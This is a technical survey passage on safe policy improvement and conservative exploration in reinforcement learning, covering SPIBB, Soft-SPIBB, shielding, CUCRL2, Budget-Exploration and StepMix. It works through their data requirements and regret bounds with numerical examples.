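In another test, Laroche and colleagues kept the same baseline but varied the noise in the helicopter's movements. Less noise made the baseline perform better, which left SPIBB-DQN less room for improvement. More noise made the target hard to aim at, but SPIBB-DQN still improved on the baseline.

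The worst 10% consists of 30 runs, which could all come from two unlucky logs, so this experiment is much weaker evidence about rare failures than the gridworld one. The theorem does not cover SPIBB-DQN, since both the network's estimates and the pseudo-counts can be wrong. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same objection to extending SPIBB and similar methods beyond small sets of states. The distance formula suits a helicopter, where nearby positions and speeds have similar effects, better than it would suit customers or text, where someone would first have to define similarity.

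## 2019 to 2026: how much data baseline bootstrapping needs

In the gridworld experiments, count thresholds (N∧) of 10 or 20 were usually enough to keep SPIBB above the baseline, but its theorem gives a useful guarantee only when the threshold is in the millions. Since 2019, researchers have replaced the hard threshold, tightened the bound and added knowledge about the environment to reduce the data needed.

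### From 150 observations to eight million

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* gives a number of observations that is sufficient if every state-action pair in the log reaches it:

N∧ = 8V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ).

With this much data, the best policy in the estimated model falls short of the baseline by more than the slack ζ with probability at most δ. Suppose there are 25 states and four actions, as in the gridworld, with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, and the slack is a tenth of V, the largest possible return. Then V²/ζ² is 100, 1/(1 − γ)² is 400 and the logarithm is 25.6, so

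N∧ = 8 × 100 × 400 × 25.6, or about 8.2 million.

Each of the 100 pairs needs this many observations. Even if the data were spread evenly across the pairs, the log would have to contain 820 million decisions, or about 46 million episodes at the baseline's typical 18 moves per episode. The largest log in the gridworld experiment had 10,000 episodes.

Estimating a single average to within a tenth of its range takes only about 150 observations at the same δ, by the Hoeffding calculation. The table shows where the rest of the increase comes from.

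| Source of the increase | Factor | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| One average, measured to within 10% of its range | | 150 |
| Errors build up over a horizon of about 20 decisions | 400 | 60,000 |
| Estimates for all pairs and all groups of next states must be accurate at once | 8.6 | 510,000 |
| Constants in the proof | 16 | 8.2 million |

The horizon has the largest effect on the data requirement. With γ = 0.99 the requirement would be 25 times larger, and with γ = 0.9 it would be a quarter as large. The requirement also grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, because of the factor 2^|S| inside the logarithm.

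The formula applies only when every pair reaches the threshold. SPIBB's own theorem, which lets some pairs fall short, has a larger constant. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) rearrange that theorem and get 32 in place of 8, which raises the threshold in the example to about 33 million. They set the new policy's estimated gain to zero because it is unknown before the algorithm runs. Laroche and colleagues, who introduced SPIBB, suspect but have not proved that a factor of 2 in their proof is unnecessary. Removing it would bring the threshold back to 8 million.

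### What a tuned threshold guarantees

With N∧ = 10, the theorem still holds, but the slack in the example is 181 times the largest possible return, before subtracting the estimated gain. No policy can lose more than twice the largest return, so the theorem does not exclude any possible loss. The slack is smaller than the largest return only with more than about 330,000 observations per pair.

Researchers therefore usually choose N∧ by experiment. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) found that the bounds of the provably safe methods need huge amounts of data to be useful in practice.

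The evidence for a tuned threshold is empirical. In the gridworld experiments, N∧ = 20 worked in the worst 1% of 100,000 runs. This does not imply that it will work with probability 1 − δ in a shop, where rewards may be noisier and the baseline may behave differently. Tuning the threshold for the shop would require a simulator accurate enough to measure each policy's true performance.

A company without a simulator could hold out part of its log and use it to apply the 2015 test of Thomas and colleagues to the policy that SPIBB produces. The guarantee would then come from the test, so N∧ could take any value, but long episodes could again require a lot of data.

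### Replacing the threshold with a cap on error

A hard threshold treats nine observations like none and ten like a million. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, allow small changes where data are thin and larger ones where data are plentiful. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, limits the total change in each state s:

Σ e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ C.

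The sum is over actions, π_b is the baseline policy, e(s, a) is an upper bound on the estimation error for the state-action pair, and C is a cap that the user chooses. Since e is proportional to 1/√N for a pair with N observations, four times the data lets the policy move twice as far from the baseline. SPIBB is the special case in which e is infinite when N is below the threshold and C/2 when N is above it.

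In the earlier shop example, the log contains 20 visits in which the shop did nothing, 12 in which it sent an email and 8 in which it sent a coupon. The estimated values are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.90. If the error is 1/√N, it is 0.22 for doing nothing and 0.35 for the coupon. Moving a probability of m from doing nothing to the coupon uses 0.58m of the cap, so with a cap of 0.1 the shop can move about 0.17.

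| Method | Probability of nothing, email, coupon | Value if the coupon is worth 0.90 | Value if it is worth 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| SPIBB, N∧ = 10 | 0, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Soft-SPIBB, cap of 0.1 | 0.33, 0.30, 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 |

Soft-SPIBB uses the whole cap on the coupon because the coupon offers the largest estimated gain per unit of error. It earns more than SPIBB if the eight observations were representative. If they were high by chance, it earns less than the baseline, though the cap limits the loss.

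Nadjahi and colleagues give an exact algorithm, which solves a small linear program in every state, and an approximate one. The approximate algorithm repeatedly moves probability from the worst action to the action with the best gain per unit of error. According to Scholl and colleagues, the two perform about equally well, but the exact one takes considerably longer.

In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) summarize the experiments. On randomly generated environments, SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB were the most reliable methods and tied with the reward-adjusted method on average performance. On a task with continuous states, both SPIBB methods did much better than the reward-adjusted method and a standard deep Q-network, and Soft-SPIBB did especially well.

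### The mistake in the safety argument

Nadjahi and colleagues gave two theorems. The first covers only "advantageous" policies. A policy is advantageous if, in every state, choosing one action with it and then following the baseline has an estimated value at least as high as following the baseline throughout. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a policy performs at most CV/(1 − γ) worse than the baseline. Soft-SPIBB's policy meets this condition after one round of policy improvement, but may not after further rounds.

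The second theorem was meant to cover the full algorithm. It assumes that the error bound does not grow too quickly along an episode. From any state-action pair, the average error at the next pair under the baseline must be at most κ times the current error, for some κ below 1/γ. Without this limit, errors can grow faster than discounting shrinks them, and the proof cannot bound their sum.

Scholl and colleagues disproved the assumption with a simple environment. A single action leads from the starting state to one of n final states with equal probability. If the log contains N episodes, it has N observations of the starting state-action pair but about N/n of each final state. Error is proportional to one over the square root of the count, so the average error at the next step is at least √n times the current error. For γ = 0.95, two final states are enough to break the assumption, because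 √2 is about 1.41 and 1/γ is about 1.05. For any γ below 1, there is an n that breaks it, however large the log is.

The branching in this example is common. If a shop sends an email and customers respond in several ways, each response is observed fewer times than the email. The counterexample invalidates the proof but doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB usually performs badly. Scholl and colleagues point out, however, that later papers had repeated the claim that it was provably safe.

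Their corrected version, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, also requires the policy to be advantageous, and they prove that it is safe. They tested a variant without a safety proof, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which follows an idea from the original SPIBB paper. It performed best of all the SPIBB algorithms on two benchmarks. The relaxed variant of SPIBB had also done better than the proven one in most experiments.

The corrected version still needs a lot of data. By the first theorem, a slack of a tenth of V with γ = 0.95 requires a cap of 0.005. The error bound in this theorem does not contain the factor 2^|S|, so with 25 states and four actions its logarithm is only 8.3. The table shows how many observations each of two actions needs before the learner may move probability from one to the other. Scholl and colleagues adapted the proof further, so the exact constants may differ.

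| Probability moved | Observations of each action |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 10 |
| 10% | 27,000 |
| 100% | 2.7 million |

The amount of data needed grows with the square of the change from the baseline. With ten observations of each action, the proven version hardly departs from the baseline, so its main advantage over a hard threshold is that it can start with tiny steps, as conservative policy iteration does.

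### When nobody recorded the baseline

SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB need the baseline's action probabilities. A hospital's records show which treatments its doctors chose, but not how likely they were to choose them. Simão and colleagues estimate these probabilities from the log. If doctors saw patients in a certain state 40 times and prescribed a drug 10 of those times, the estimate is 0.25. If a state never appears in the log, they give every action the same probability.

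They split the comparison with the true baseline into two parts. SPIBB's theorem limits how far the new policy can fall below the estimated baseline. A second bound limits how far the estimated baseline can fall below the true one, and adds the following to the slack:

(2R/(1 − γ)) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2n ),

where R is the largest reward for a single decision and n is the number of episodes. The permitted failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. The proof argues informally that estimating the baseline from the same log can only bring the estimate closer to the logged behaviour.

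With 25 states, four actions and δ′ = 0.01, about 64,000 episodes are enough to keep the added slack below a tenth of R/(1 − γ), far fewer than the main theorem requires. In the gridworld, however, the agent earns a reward only once per episode, so the largest return is 1 while R/(1 − γ) is 20. Keeping the added slack below 0.1 would take 400 times as many episodes.

In experiments on random environments and a task with continuous states, using an estimated baseline performed almost as well as using the true one. It also did much better than the competing methods, particularly with small datasets in the continuous task.

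The theorem extends whatever guarantee the underlying method has, so it covers SPIBB but not the uncorrected form of Soft-SPIBB. Estimating the baseline can also miss rare actions. If doctors choose a treatment 10% of the time in some state and the log contains five visits to that state, there is a 59% chance that the treatment never appears. The estimated baseline then gives it a probability of zero, so SPIBB drops it, whereas with the true baseline SPIBB would have kept it at 10%.

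### A tighter bound for the same algorithm

The amount of data SPIBB requires grows with the number of states because the proof allows every action to lead to any group of states. With 25 states there are 2^25, or about 34 million, such groups. Wienhöft and colleagues reduce this number by describing each action as a series of events with two outcomes each.

Suppose a lapsed customer who receives a coupon becomes a regular with probability 0.3, stays lapsed with probability 0.5 and closes the account with probability 0.2. The same outcome can be described as two yes-or-no events, the first being whether the customer becomes a regular. If not, the second is whether the customer stays lapsed, which has probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The overall probabilities are unchanged, since 0.7 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The intermediate steps add no reward or discount, so every policy performs the same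 in both descriptions.

This conversion adds intermediate states, so there are more estimates to control, but each has only two possible outcomes. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, restate the result. The logarithm becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ), which grows only logarithmically with the number of states. The conversion is used only in the proof, so a company can run SPIBB unchanged and claim a smaller slack.

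Wienhöft and colleagues give a second bound, which replaces a general inequality with a more precise calculation for events with two outcomes, based on the inverse incomplete beta function. The table applies all three bounds to the running example, with more states in the lower rows. The calculations again leave out the estimated gain.

| States | Original SPIBB bound | Two-outcome bound | Two-outcome bound with beta function |
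|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 million | 18 million | 13 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 22 million | 17 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 28 million | 22 million |

The best bound reduces the requirement by a factor of 40 with 1,000 states, but by a factor of only 2.5 with 25 states, because neither improvement changes the factor of 400 from the horizon or the factor of 100 from the slack. At N∧ = 10, the slack in the small example falls from 181 times the largest return to about 73 times, so the theorem still gives no useful guarantee at the thresholds that experiments use.

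If a designer knows that no action leads to more than four states, replacing 2^25 with 2^4 in the original bound gives about 14 million. The two-outcome bound has the advantage of not requiring this knowledge. Wienhöft and colleagues also compared their bounds with the original on three standard benchmarks and reported that theirs required significantly less data for the same guarantee.

### Sharing data between similar transitions

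Engelen and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by using known connections between different parts of an environment. For example, the chance of slipping on a slippery grid may be the same on every square, and a robot's motor may fail with the same probability whatever the robot is doing. SPIBB ignores these connections and estimates each state-action pair separately.

Their parametric version of SPIBB needs to know which transitions share the same unknown probabilities, but not what those probabilities are. If two state-action pairs have exactly the same pattern of outcomes, the algorithm pools their observations, uses the total to estimate both, and compares it with N∧. If 50 pairs share a pattern and the threshold is 13 million, each pair needs on average about 260,000 observations of its own.

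Pooling never lowers a pair's count, so the learner copies the baseline only for pairs where SPIBB would too. SPIBB's proof still applies because the pooled observations are repetitions of the same random event. The algorithm does not pool pairs that share only some of their probabilities, so it can miss some available information.

Two further techniques remove actions before the learner uses any data. The first calculates each state's value twice, as in a game where the other player picks the random outcomes, once to help the learner and once to hurt it. If one action in a state guarantees a return of at least 0.5 and another can return at most 0.4, an optimal policy never takes the second, so the learner needs no data about it. The second technique uses a logic solver to check whether any possible values of the unknown probabilities make an action worthwhile. It can remove more actions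 but takes more computation.

Engelen and colleagues tested the techniques on four standard benchmarks and a new one based on rock-paper-scissors. They report that the techniques together make SPIBB several orders of magnitude more data-efficient with the same guarantee. That is a much larger improvement than the tighter bound gives on a small problem, but it depends on the description being correct. If one corner of the grid is more slippery than the rest, pooling produces a large count but a wrong estimate, and the learner will depart from the baseline there as if the estimate were reliable.

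### Adding a shield

SPIBB falls back on the baseline where data are scarce, so it repeats the baseline's mistakes there. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines SPIBB with a shield, a rule that forbids dangerous actions. "Safe" here means avoiding specified states, such as holes in a frozen lake, regardless of the policy's return.

The user must specify the unsafe states, the target states and which transitions are possible. The method then works as follows:

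1. It computes a confidence interval for the probability of every possible transition.
2. For each action, it calculates the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, if the true probabilities are the worst ones within the intervals and the agent afterwards acts as safely as possible.
3. It forbids actions whose worst-case chance of failure is above a limit, which was 20% on three benchmarks and 1% on the fourth.
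4. It removes the forbidden actions from the baseline, divides their probability equally among the allowed ones, and runs SPIBB from this shielded baseline.

The benchmarks were random environments with traps, a boat near a waterfall, an 8 × 8 frozen lake, and a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states. The thresholds were only 3 or 7, and each experiment had 1,000 runs. Shielded SPIBB generally did better than ordinary SPIBB on small datasets, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, and performed similarly on large ones. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. The paper reports that shielding reaches the same performance with less data, but gives no overall figure for the reduction.

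Much of this advantage probably comes from information the user supplied. On the frozen lake, each action has about three possible results, which gives roughly 770 transitions. The experiment's overall error level of 10% is split across them, so a state-action pair with fewer than five observations has confidence intervals too wide to rule out any transition probability. Narrowing the intervals to plus or minus 0.1 takes about 480 observations. On small datasets, the shield therefore relies mainly on the map of the lake and its holes, which ordinary SPIBB does not receive. The policies learned from those datasets avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

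Any improvement is relative to the shielded baseline, so if the shield forbids a risky action with a high reward, the new policy may get less reward than the original baseline did. SPIBB's proof also assumes that the baseline being improved generated the log. Here the log came from the original, unshielded baseline, so the proof does not directly apply.

### Actions the baseline never takes

SPIBB never takes an action that the baseline never took. Lowering the threshold, tightening the bound or collecting a larger log from the same baseline doesn't help, because the count for that action stays at zero. Soft-SPIBB has the same limitation, since the error bound for an unobserved action is infinite. The limitation extends beyond SPIBB, because Wang's worst-reward condition for such actions applies to any sound rule.

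Scholl and colleagues found that ignoring this limit can hurt performance when they tested DUIPI, a method that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each action's estimated value. DUIPI starts with a prior guess about every transition, so it has an estimate even for actions that never appear in the log, and it sometimes chose them. When the researchers blocked these actions wherever possible, DUIPI performed much better.

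SPIBB can also make later logs less informative. In the shop example, it moves all the probability of doing nothing to sending the email, so the next log will contain no visits in which the shop did nothing. If the shop trains only on that log, SPIBB can't bring that action back, even if customers have grown tired of emails.

A learner can go further only by assuming something about the environment. Parametric SPIBB pools data across matching state-action pairs, so it can take an action that never occurred in a given state if it has enough data on matching pairs elsewhere. Shielding may give a new action some probability because the user's map and the intervals indicate that it is safe enough, but they don't indicate its reward. Without such assumptions, the company has to collect more varied data.

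## 2020 onwards: exploring under a baseline constraint when actions have later effects

A learner that can experiment can try actions missing from a fixed log, and the loss budget of conservative bandits limits how much reward it may lose by doing so. Wu and colleagues expected their bandit strategies to carry over to reinforcement learning. But in a bandit, an experiment loses at most one round's reward, and playing the baseline in the next round starts to rebuild the budget. When actions have later effects, an experiment can also reduce the reward in later rounds, and returning to the baseline may not start to rebuild the budget right away.

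### An action that costs reward later

Suppose a customer is either active or lapsed. A shop's baseline policy earns 0.5 per step from an active customer, who then stays active. A lapsed customer buys nothing and becomes active again with probability 0.25 after each step, so a lapse lasts four steps on average. The shop could instead send a pushy sales message that earns 0.6 at once but always makes the customer lapse. If the shop may lose at most a fraction α = 0.1 of the baseline's earnings, the minimum it must have earned in total rises by 0.45 per step.

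The table shows what happens on average if the shop sends the message once, with an empty budget, and then returns to the baseline.

| Step | Action | Expected reward | Change in budget | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | Baseline | 0 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| 5 | Baseline | 0.29 | −0.16 | −1.02 |
| 10 | Baseline | 0.45 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 20 | Baseline | 0.50 | +0.05 | −0.89 |
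| 38 | Baseline | 0.50 | +0.05 | 0 |

A test based only on the immediate reward would allow the message, since 0.6 is above the minimum. The budget then falls for eight steps in a row, even though the shop only follows its baseline, and does not recover until step 38. To send the message without breaking the constraint, the shop must first accumulate 1.25 in its budget, which takes 25 baseline steps.

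Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, identify the later effects of actions as the main difference from bandits. The constraint compares the learner with a baseline that has run from the beginning. A learner in a worse state, such as one that has lost a customer the baseline would have kept, may fall further behind even when it copies the baseline exactly.

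### Which constraint a learner can meet

The most natural constraint would compare the rewards the learner receives with those the baseline would have received. When rewards are random, no learner can guarantee that it will satisfy this constraint, because even the optimal policy can have a run of bad luck. An allowance for luck would have to grow as √t over t steps, so the constraint would become steadily looser.

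Garcelon and colleagues also reject two other constraints. One replaces each policy's reward with its gain, its long-run average reward per step. The baseline's gain in the example is 0.5, so this constraint would count a reward of 0.5 at step 2, when the customer has lapsed and pays nothing. The other averages over all possible runs, including the different policies the learner would have chosen after different rewards. A learner sees only one run, so it can't estimate this average from its data. It could simulate itself in an estimated model, but the error in the simulated total would grow with the length of the run.

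Their own constraint takes the sequence of policies that the learner actually chose, μ, as fixed and averages only over the states and rewards that this sequence could have produced. After every step t,

E[r₁ + … + r_t | μ] ≥ (1 − α) E[r₁ + … + r_t | π_b],

where π_b is the baseline and both sides begin in the same state. The learner must meet this at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As in conservative bandits, bad luck does not count against it.

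The constraint is much simpler if the process restarts after every H steps. The learner chooses one policy per episode, and the expected returns of its policies must add up to at least 1 − α times the baseline's total. Each policy then acts like a bandit arm, because any harm it does ends with the episode.

### Choosing between a candidate and the baseline

For the episodic case, Garcelon and colleagues add a budget check to UCB-VI, an algorithm that explores by optimism. In each episode, their version does the following:

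1. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from past exploratory episodes.
2. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each state-action pair, larger for pairs with little data, and finds the best policy under these inflated rewards. This is the candidate.
3. It evaluates the candidate again with the bonus subtracted, which gives a lower confidence bound on its return.
4. It adds this bound to the bounds it computed for earlier candidates and to the known return of each past baseline episode.
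5. If the sum meets the required minimum, it runs the candidate for the whole episode. Otherwise, it runs the baseline.

The average-reward case has no restarts, so the learner divides time into phases and follows one policy in each. The algorithm for this case, CUCRL2, starts with all the models that are plausible given the data. Its candidate is the policy with the highest gain in any of these models. It then computes the lowest gain that this policy could have in any of them.

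A policy may earn less in a short phase than its gain suggests, because the phase may begin in a bad state. CUCRL2 therefore also subtracts the span, which measures how much the starting state can affect total earnings. The span of the shop's baseline is 2, since a lapsed customer loses the shop an average of four steps' earnings at 0.5 per step. Over t steps, the baseline earns between 0.5t − 2 and 0.5t + 2 from any starting state.

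CUCRL2 must also decide before it knows how long the phase will last. A phase normally ends once the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. Garcelon and colleagues add the rule that no phase may be more than one step longer than the one before it, so the algorithm can check the budget for the longest possible phase.

### What the constraint adds to the regret

In the episodic case, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically with the length of the run, as in Conservative UCB. In the average-reward case, the proven bound on the number of baseline steps grows as √T over T steps. Total regret still grows as √T, as it does for UCRL2, the unconstrained algorithm on which CUCRL2 builds.

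The number is larger partly because of the deduction for the starting state. Each phase is at most one step longer than the last, so a run of a million steps has at least 1,414 phases. Deducting 2 for each phase removes over 2,800 in total, and the shop needs about 57,000 baseline steps to save that much at 0.05 per step.

The bound also requires ergodicity, meaning that every policy eventually reaches every state. It depends on the worst-case diameter, which is the longest average time any policy takes to get from one state to another. For each pair of states, UCRL2 requires only that some policy can get from one to the other, and its bound depends on how long the fastest such policy takes.

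The example above fails this requirement because under the baseline an active customer never lapses. If 1% of active customers lapsed at each step, the worst-case diameter would be 100 steps, while the fastest policies would need at most 4. For a run of a million steps with δ = 0.05, the published bound then allows about 80 billion baseline steps, so it doesn't limit how often the baseline is used in that run. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether ergodicity and the worst-case diameter are unavoidable.

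One test of CUCRL2 used a simulated stockroom with room for six items and random demand. The baseline's average reward was 0.565 per step, against 0.603 for the optimal policy. Over 70,000 steps and 100 runs, CUCRL2 followed the baseline at first, then alternated between baseline and exploratory policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. It reached this last stage sooner when α was larger. CUCRL2 never broke the constraint at any α tested, whereas UCRL2 often broke it in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

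In these experiments, CUCRL2 re-evaluated its past policies with the latest data in each phase. This makes the budget estimate more accurate, but the proof covers only the version that keeps its original estimates.

### Turning any learner into a conservative one

*A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner can satisfy the constraint without checking its budget in every episode. The method starts from any unconstrained learner whose regret after m episodes is at most C√m, for every m. Let V be the baseline's expected return and Δ₀ the gap between the baseline and the optimal policy.

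The optimal policy exceeds the required minimum by αV + Δ₀ per episode. After m exploratory episodes, the learner can therefore be below the minimum by at most

C√m − (αV + Δ₀)m.

This shortfall rises at first and then falls, because regret grows more slowly than m. Its maximum is C²/(4(αV + Δ₀)). Each baseline episode saves αV, so the learner needs

C²/(4αV(αV + Δ₀))

baseline episodes, after which it can explore freely for as long as it likes. Yang and colleagues call this method Budget-Exploration.

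In the earlier bandit example with four alternatives and a million rounds, BudgetFirst waited 40,000 rounds because it saved enough budget for the entire run. With αV = 0.05, Δ₀ = 0.1 and C = 2, again leaving out constants and logarithms, Budget-Exploration waits only 133 rounds. Its shortfall peaks after 44 exploratory rounds, so it only needs to save enough to cover that peak. If C is ten times larger, to allow for constants, BudgetFirst would wait 400,000 rounds and Budget-Exploration about 13,300.

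Budget-Exploration requires the user to know Δ₀, which a company usually doesn't. The company could assume Δ₀ is zero, which is always cautious enough but lengthens the wait in the example from 133 rounds to 400. Yang and colleagues instead give a second algorithm, LCBCE, which checks the learner's lower confidence bounds before each episode and plays the baseline if the budget is too low. Its regret bound is of the same order if those lower bounds are not too loose.

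### The price no learner can avoid

The same argument works in reverse. If the baseline episodes are left out, what remains of any conservative learner is an unconstrained one. Every unconstrained learner has regret of at least ξ√m on some problem, where ξ depends on the type of problem. Its shortfall must therefore reach the order of ξ²/(αV + Δ₀) if it explores for long enough, and it needs baseline episodes to cover this. Over T episodes, for large enough T, the regret is at least of order

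max { ξ√T, ξ²Δ₀/(αV(αV + Δ₀)) }.

The second term is the extra regret caused by the constraint. It does not grow with T, so its share of the total regret shrinks as T increases. It also disappears as the baseline approaches the optimum. The lower bound of Wu and colleagues puts this extra regret at K/(αμ0) for K arms, but according to Yang and colleagues it holds only if Δ₀ is at least 9αμ0, a condition the new bound does not require.

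The baseline constraint adds much more regret when actions have later effects. For an episodic process with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, ξ² is H³SA. With 25 states, four actions and 20 steps, that is 800,000, compared with 4 for the bandit. Suppose the baseline earns 10 per episode, the optimal policy earns 12 and α is 0.1. Leaving out constants, the learner must then follow the baseline for about 267,000 episodes, which adds about 533,000 to the regret. The ordinary regret from learning, ξ√T, exceeds this only after about 356,000 episodes.

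Budget-Exploration and LCBCE match the lower bound up to constants and logarithms when they use a suitable learner. Garcelon and colleagues' bound for the episodic case is larger by a factor of SH², which is 10,000 in this example. The difference comes from the underlying learner and the analysis, not from the baseline constraint.

These methods estimate a model or rely on a learner that provides lower bounds. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) gives a model-free algorithm with a proven guarantee. It evaluates candidate policies by importance weighting, using data from several earlier policies. The paper also extends the approach to neural networks, but the full theory does not carry over.

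### A floor for every episode

A constraint on the running total lets a learner run a very bad episode after many good ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead requires the policy in every episode to have an expected return above a fixed floor. Good earlier episodes can no longer make up for a bad one, so the learner has to limit the risk within each episode.

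Their algorithm, StepMix, does this by combining the baseline with an optimistic candidate. It considers every policy that follows the baseline for the first few steps and the candidate from then on, and computes a lower confidence bound on each one's return. Suppose episodes have three steps, the floor is 2.2 and the bounds are as follows.

| Steps on the baseline before switching | Lower bound on return |
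|---|---|
| 3 (baseline throughout) | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 0 (candidate throughout) | 1.1 |

Of the policies that meet the floor, the one that switches after two steps switches earliest. StepMix mixes it with the policy that switches after one step. Giving the latter a weight of λ = (2.3 − 2.2)/(2.3 − 2.0) = 1/3 brings the lower bound down to the floor of 2.2. The learner therefore follows the baseline at step 1, follows the candidate with probability 1/3 at step 2, and always follows the candidate at step 3. If there are too few data for even the baseline's lower bound to meet the floor, StepMix plays the baseline.

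A simpler version, EpsMix, tosses a weighted coin before each episode to decide whether to follow the candidate or the baseline throughout. With the numbers above, it can choose the candidate 15% of the time. The expected return, averaged over the coin toss, meets the floor, but an episode that uses the candidate may have an expected return of only 1.1.

In stage-wise conservative bandits, small departures from the baseline gave only weak evidence. EpsMix avoids this problem by choosing at random between the baseline and the candidate for each episode. The constraint applies to the average over this random choice, so EpsMix can run the unmodified candidate in 15% of episodes.

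Let d be the margin between the baseline's return and the floor. Li and colleagues prove that StepMix's regret grows with the number of episodes at the same rate as an unconstrained learner's. Ignoring logarithms, the floor adds a term of order H³SAΔ₀(1/d² + S/d), which does not grow with the number of episodes. They call this near-optimal because Yang and colleagues' lower bound, which also applies here, contains Δ₀/(d(d + Δ₀)) in place of Δ₀/d².

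They describe the difference between the bounds as a constant factor, but the ratio of these two expressions is 1 + Δ₀/d. With Δ₀ = 2, the ratio is 3 when the margin d is 1 and 11 when d is 0.2. For small margins, a floor on every episode may therefore still reduce performance considerably more than a constraint on the running total.

Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on a small random environment with five states, five actions and three steps per episode. Neither broke the constraint in ten trials, though that is too few to detect rare failures. Both converged to the optimal policy, but took longer when the floor was higher. The unconstrained learner broke the constraint in early episodes. On an even smaller problem, an earlier method called DOPE began to explore sooner but had much higher regret, and another, OptPess-LP, never deviated from the baseline.

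They also let the learner derive its baseline from logged data. The theorem requires H⁵SA/(d/2)² logged episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is now the margin of the policy that produced the log. For their environment and a margin of 0.4, this is about 150,000 episodes, but 5,000 to 8,000 were enough in the experiments.

*Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) goes further and limits exploration at every step of every episode. Under extra assumptions about the environment, the constraint again adds regret that does not grow with time.

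Alternating between a baseline and a learner gives no guarantee unless something limits how often the learner acts. In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) present a method that chooses between the two at every step and gradually phases out the baseline, but they state that it does not guarantee that any constraint is met.

### When the limit applies to a separate cost

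A baseline constraint protects the same reward that the learner is trying to increase. As the learner improves, its reward rises further above the floor, so the extra regret caused by the constraint stops growing. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) instead study limits on separate quantities, such as resource use. The expected total of each quantity must stay below a threshold in every episode, while the losses the learner wants to minimize can change arbitrarily between episodes.

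The learner mixes a candidate policy with a baseline policy whose costs are known to stay below every threshold by at least a margin d. With a threshold of 1.0, a baseline cost of at most 0.9, and a candidate cost that could be as high as 3.0, the learner can use the candidate in 4.8% of episodes. If the baseline cost were only 0.5, that share would be 20%. A baseline with a small margin therefore slows learning.

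Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a better baseline. It computes an optimistic estimate of ρ, the largest margin any policy could have, and finds the policy that seems to achieve it. It then computes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's margin. While the two estimates are far apart, it collects more data by running the policy mixed with the original baseline, to stay within the thresholds. The search ends when a policy has a guaranteed margin of at least half the optimistic estimate, and this policy becomes the new baseline.

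The regret over T episodes is of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, that is 11,000. Keeping the original baseline gives a bound of √T/d, or 100,000 for the same values.

Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that respects the thresholds can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. For the term 1/(dρ), they construct a case with two promising actions, only one of which respects the threshold. Until the learner knows which one, it can choose either with a total probability of only about d/ρ. Each such trial provides information of order ρ², so an episode provides about dρ on average, and the learner needs about 1/(dρ) episodes, or 1,000 in the example.

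The other term, √T/ρ, arises because the best policy may lie exactly on the threshold. The learner can't rule out that this policy's cost exceeds the threshold by about 1/√T, so it has to keep mixing in a safer but worse policy. Unlike the regret added by a baseline constraint, the regret from this mixing grows throughout the run.

### Actions that cannot be undone

All these budgets assume that the learner can recover from a bad choice. In the shop example, a lapse loses 2 units of reward on average because the customer comes back after an average of four steps. If the probability of return were 1% instead of 25%, a lapse would lose 50 units on average, and the shop would need 1,000 baseline steps to build up that much budget. If the customer never came back, no budget would be large enough. If the shop sent the message after 1,000 baseline steps, it would stay above the minimum for another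 111 steps and then break the constraint permanently.

Garcelon and colleagues assume ergodicity, which excludes this case, but CUCRL2 does not check this assumption. Its test counts losses only until the end of the next phase, with a deduction for the state in which each policy starts. If that phase can last at most 100 steps, the worst loss the test counts is about 45. Ignoring the other deductions, about 900 baseline steps would be enough for the test to approve a message that permanently drives the customer away.

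Episodic methods assume instead that every episode begins afresh. Li and colleagues argue that a floor on each episode can keep a robot from damaging itself while it learns to walk. But the floor applies to the expected return, so a policy can meet it and still sometimes wreck the robot. Suppose the baseline earns 10, the floor is 9, and a new way of walking earns 11 in 90% of episodes but wrecks the robot and earns nothing in the other 10%. Its expected return is 9.9, which is above the floor. The calculation also assumes that the next episode starts with an intact robot.

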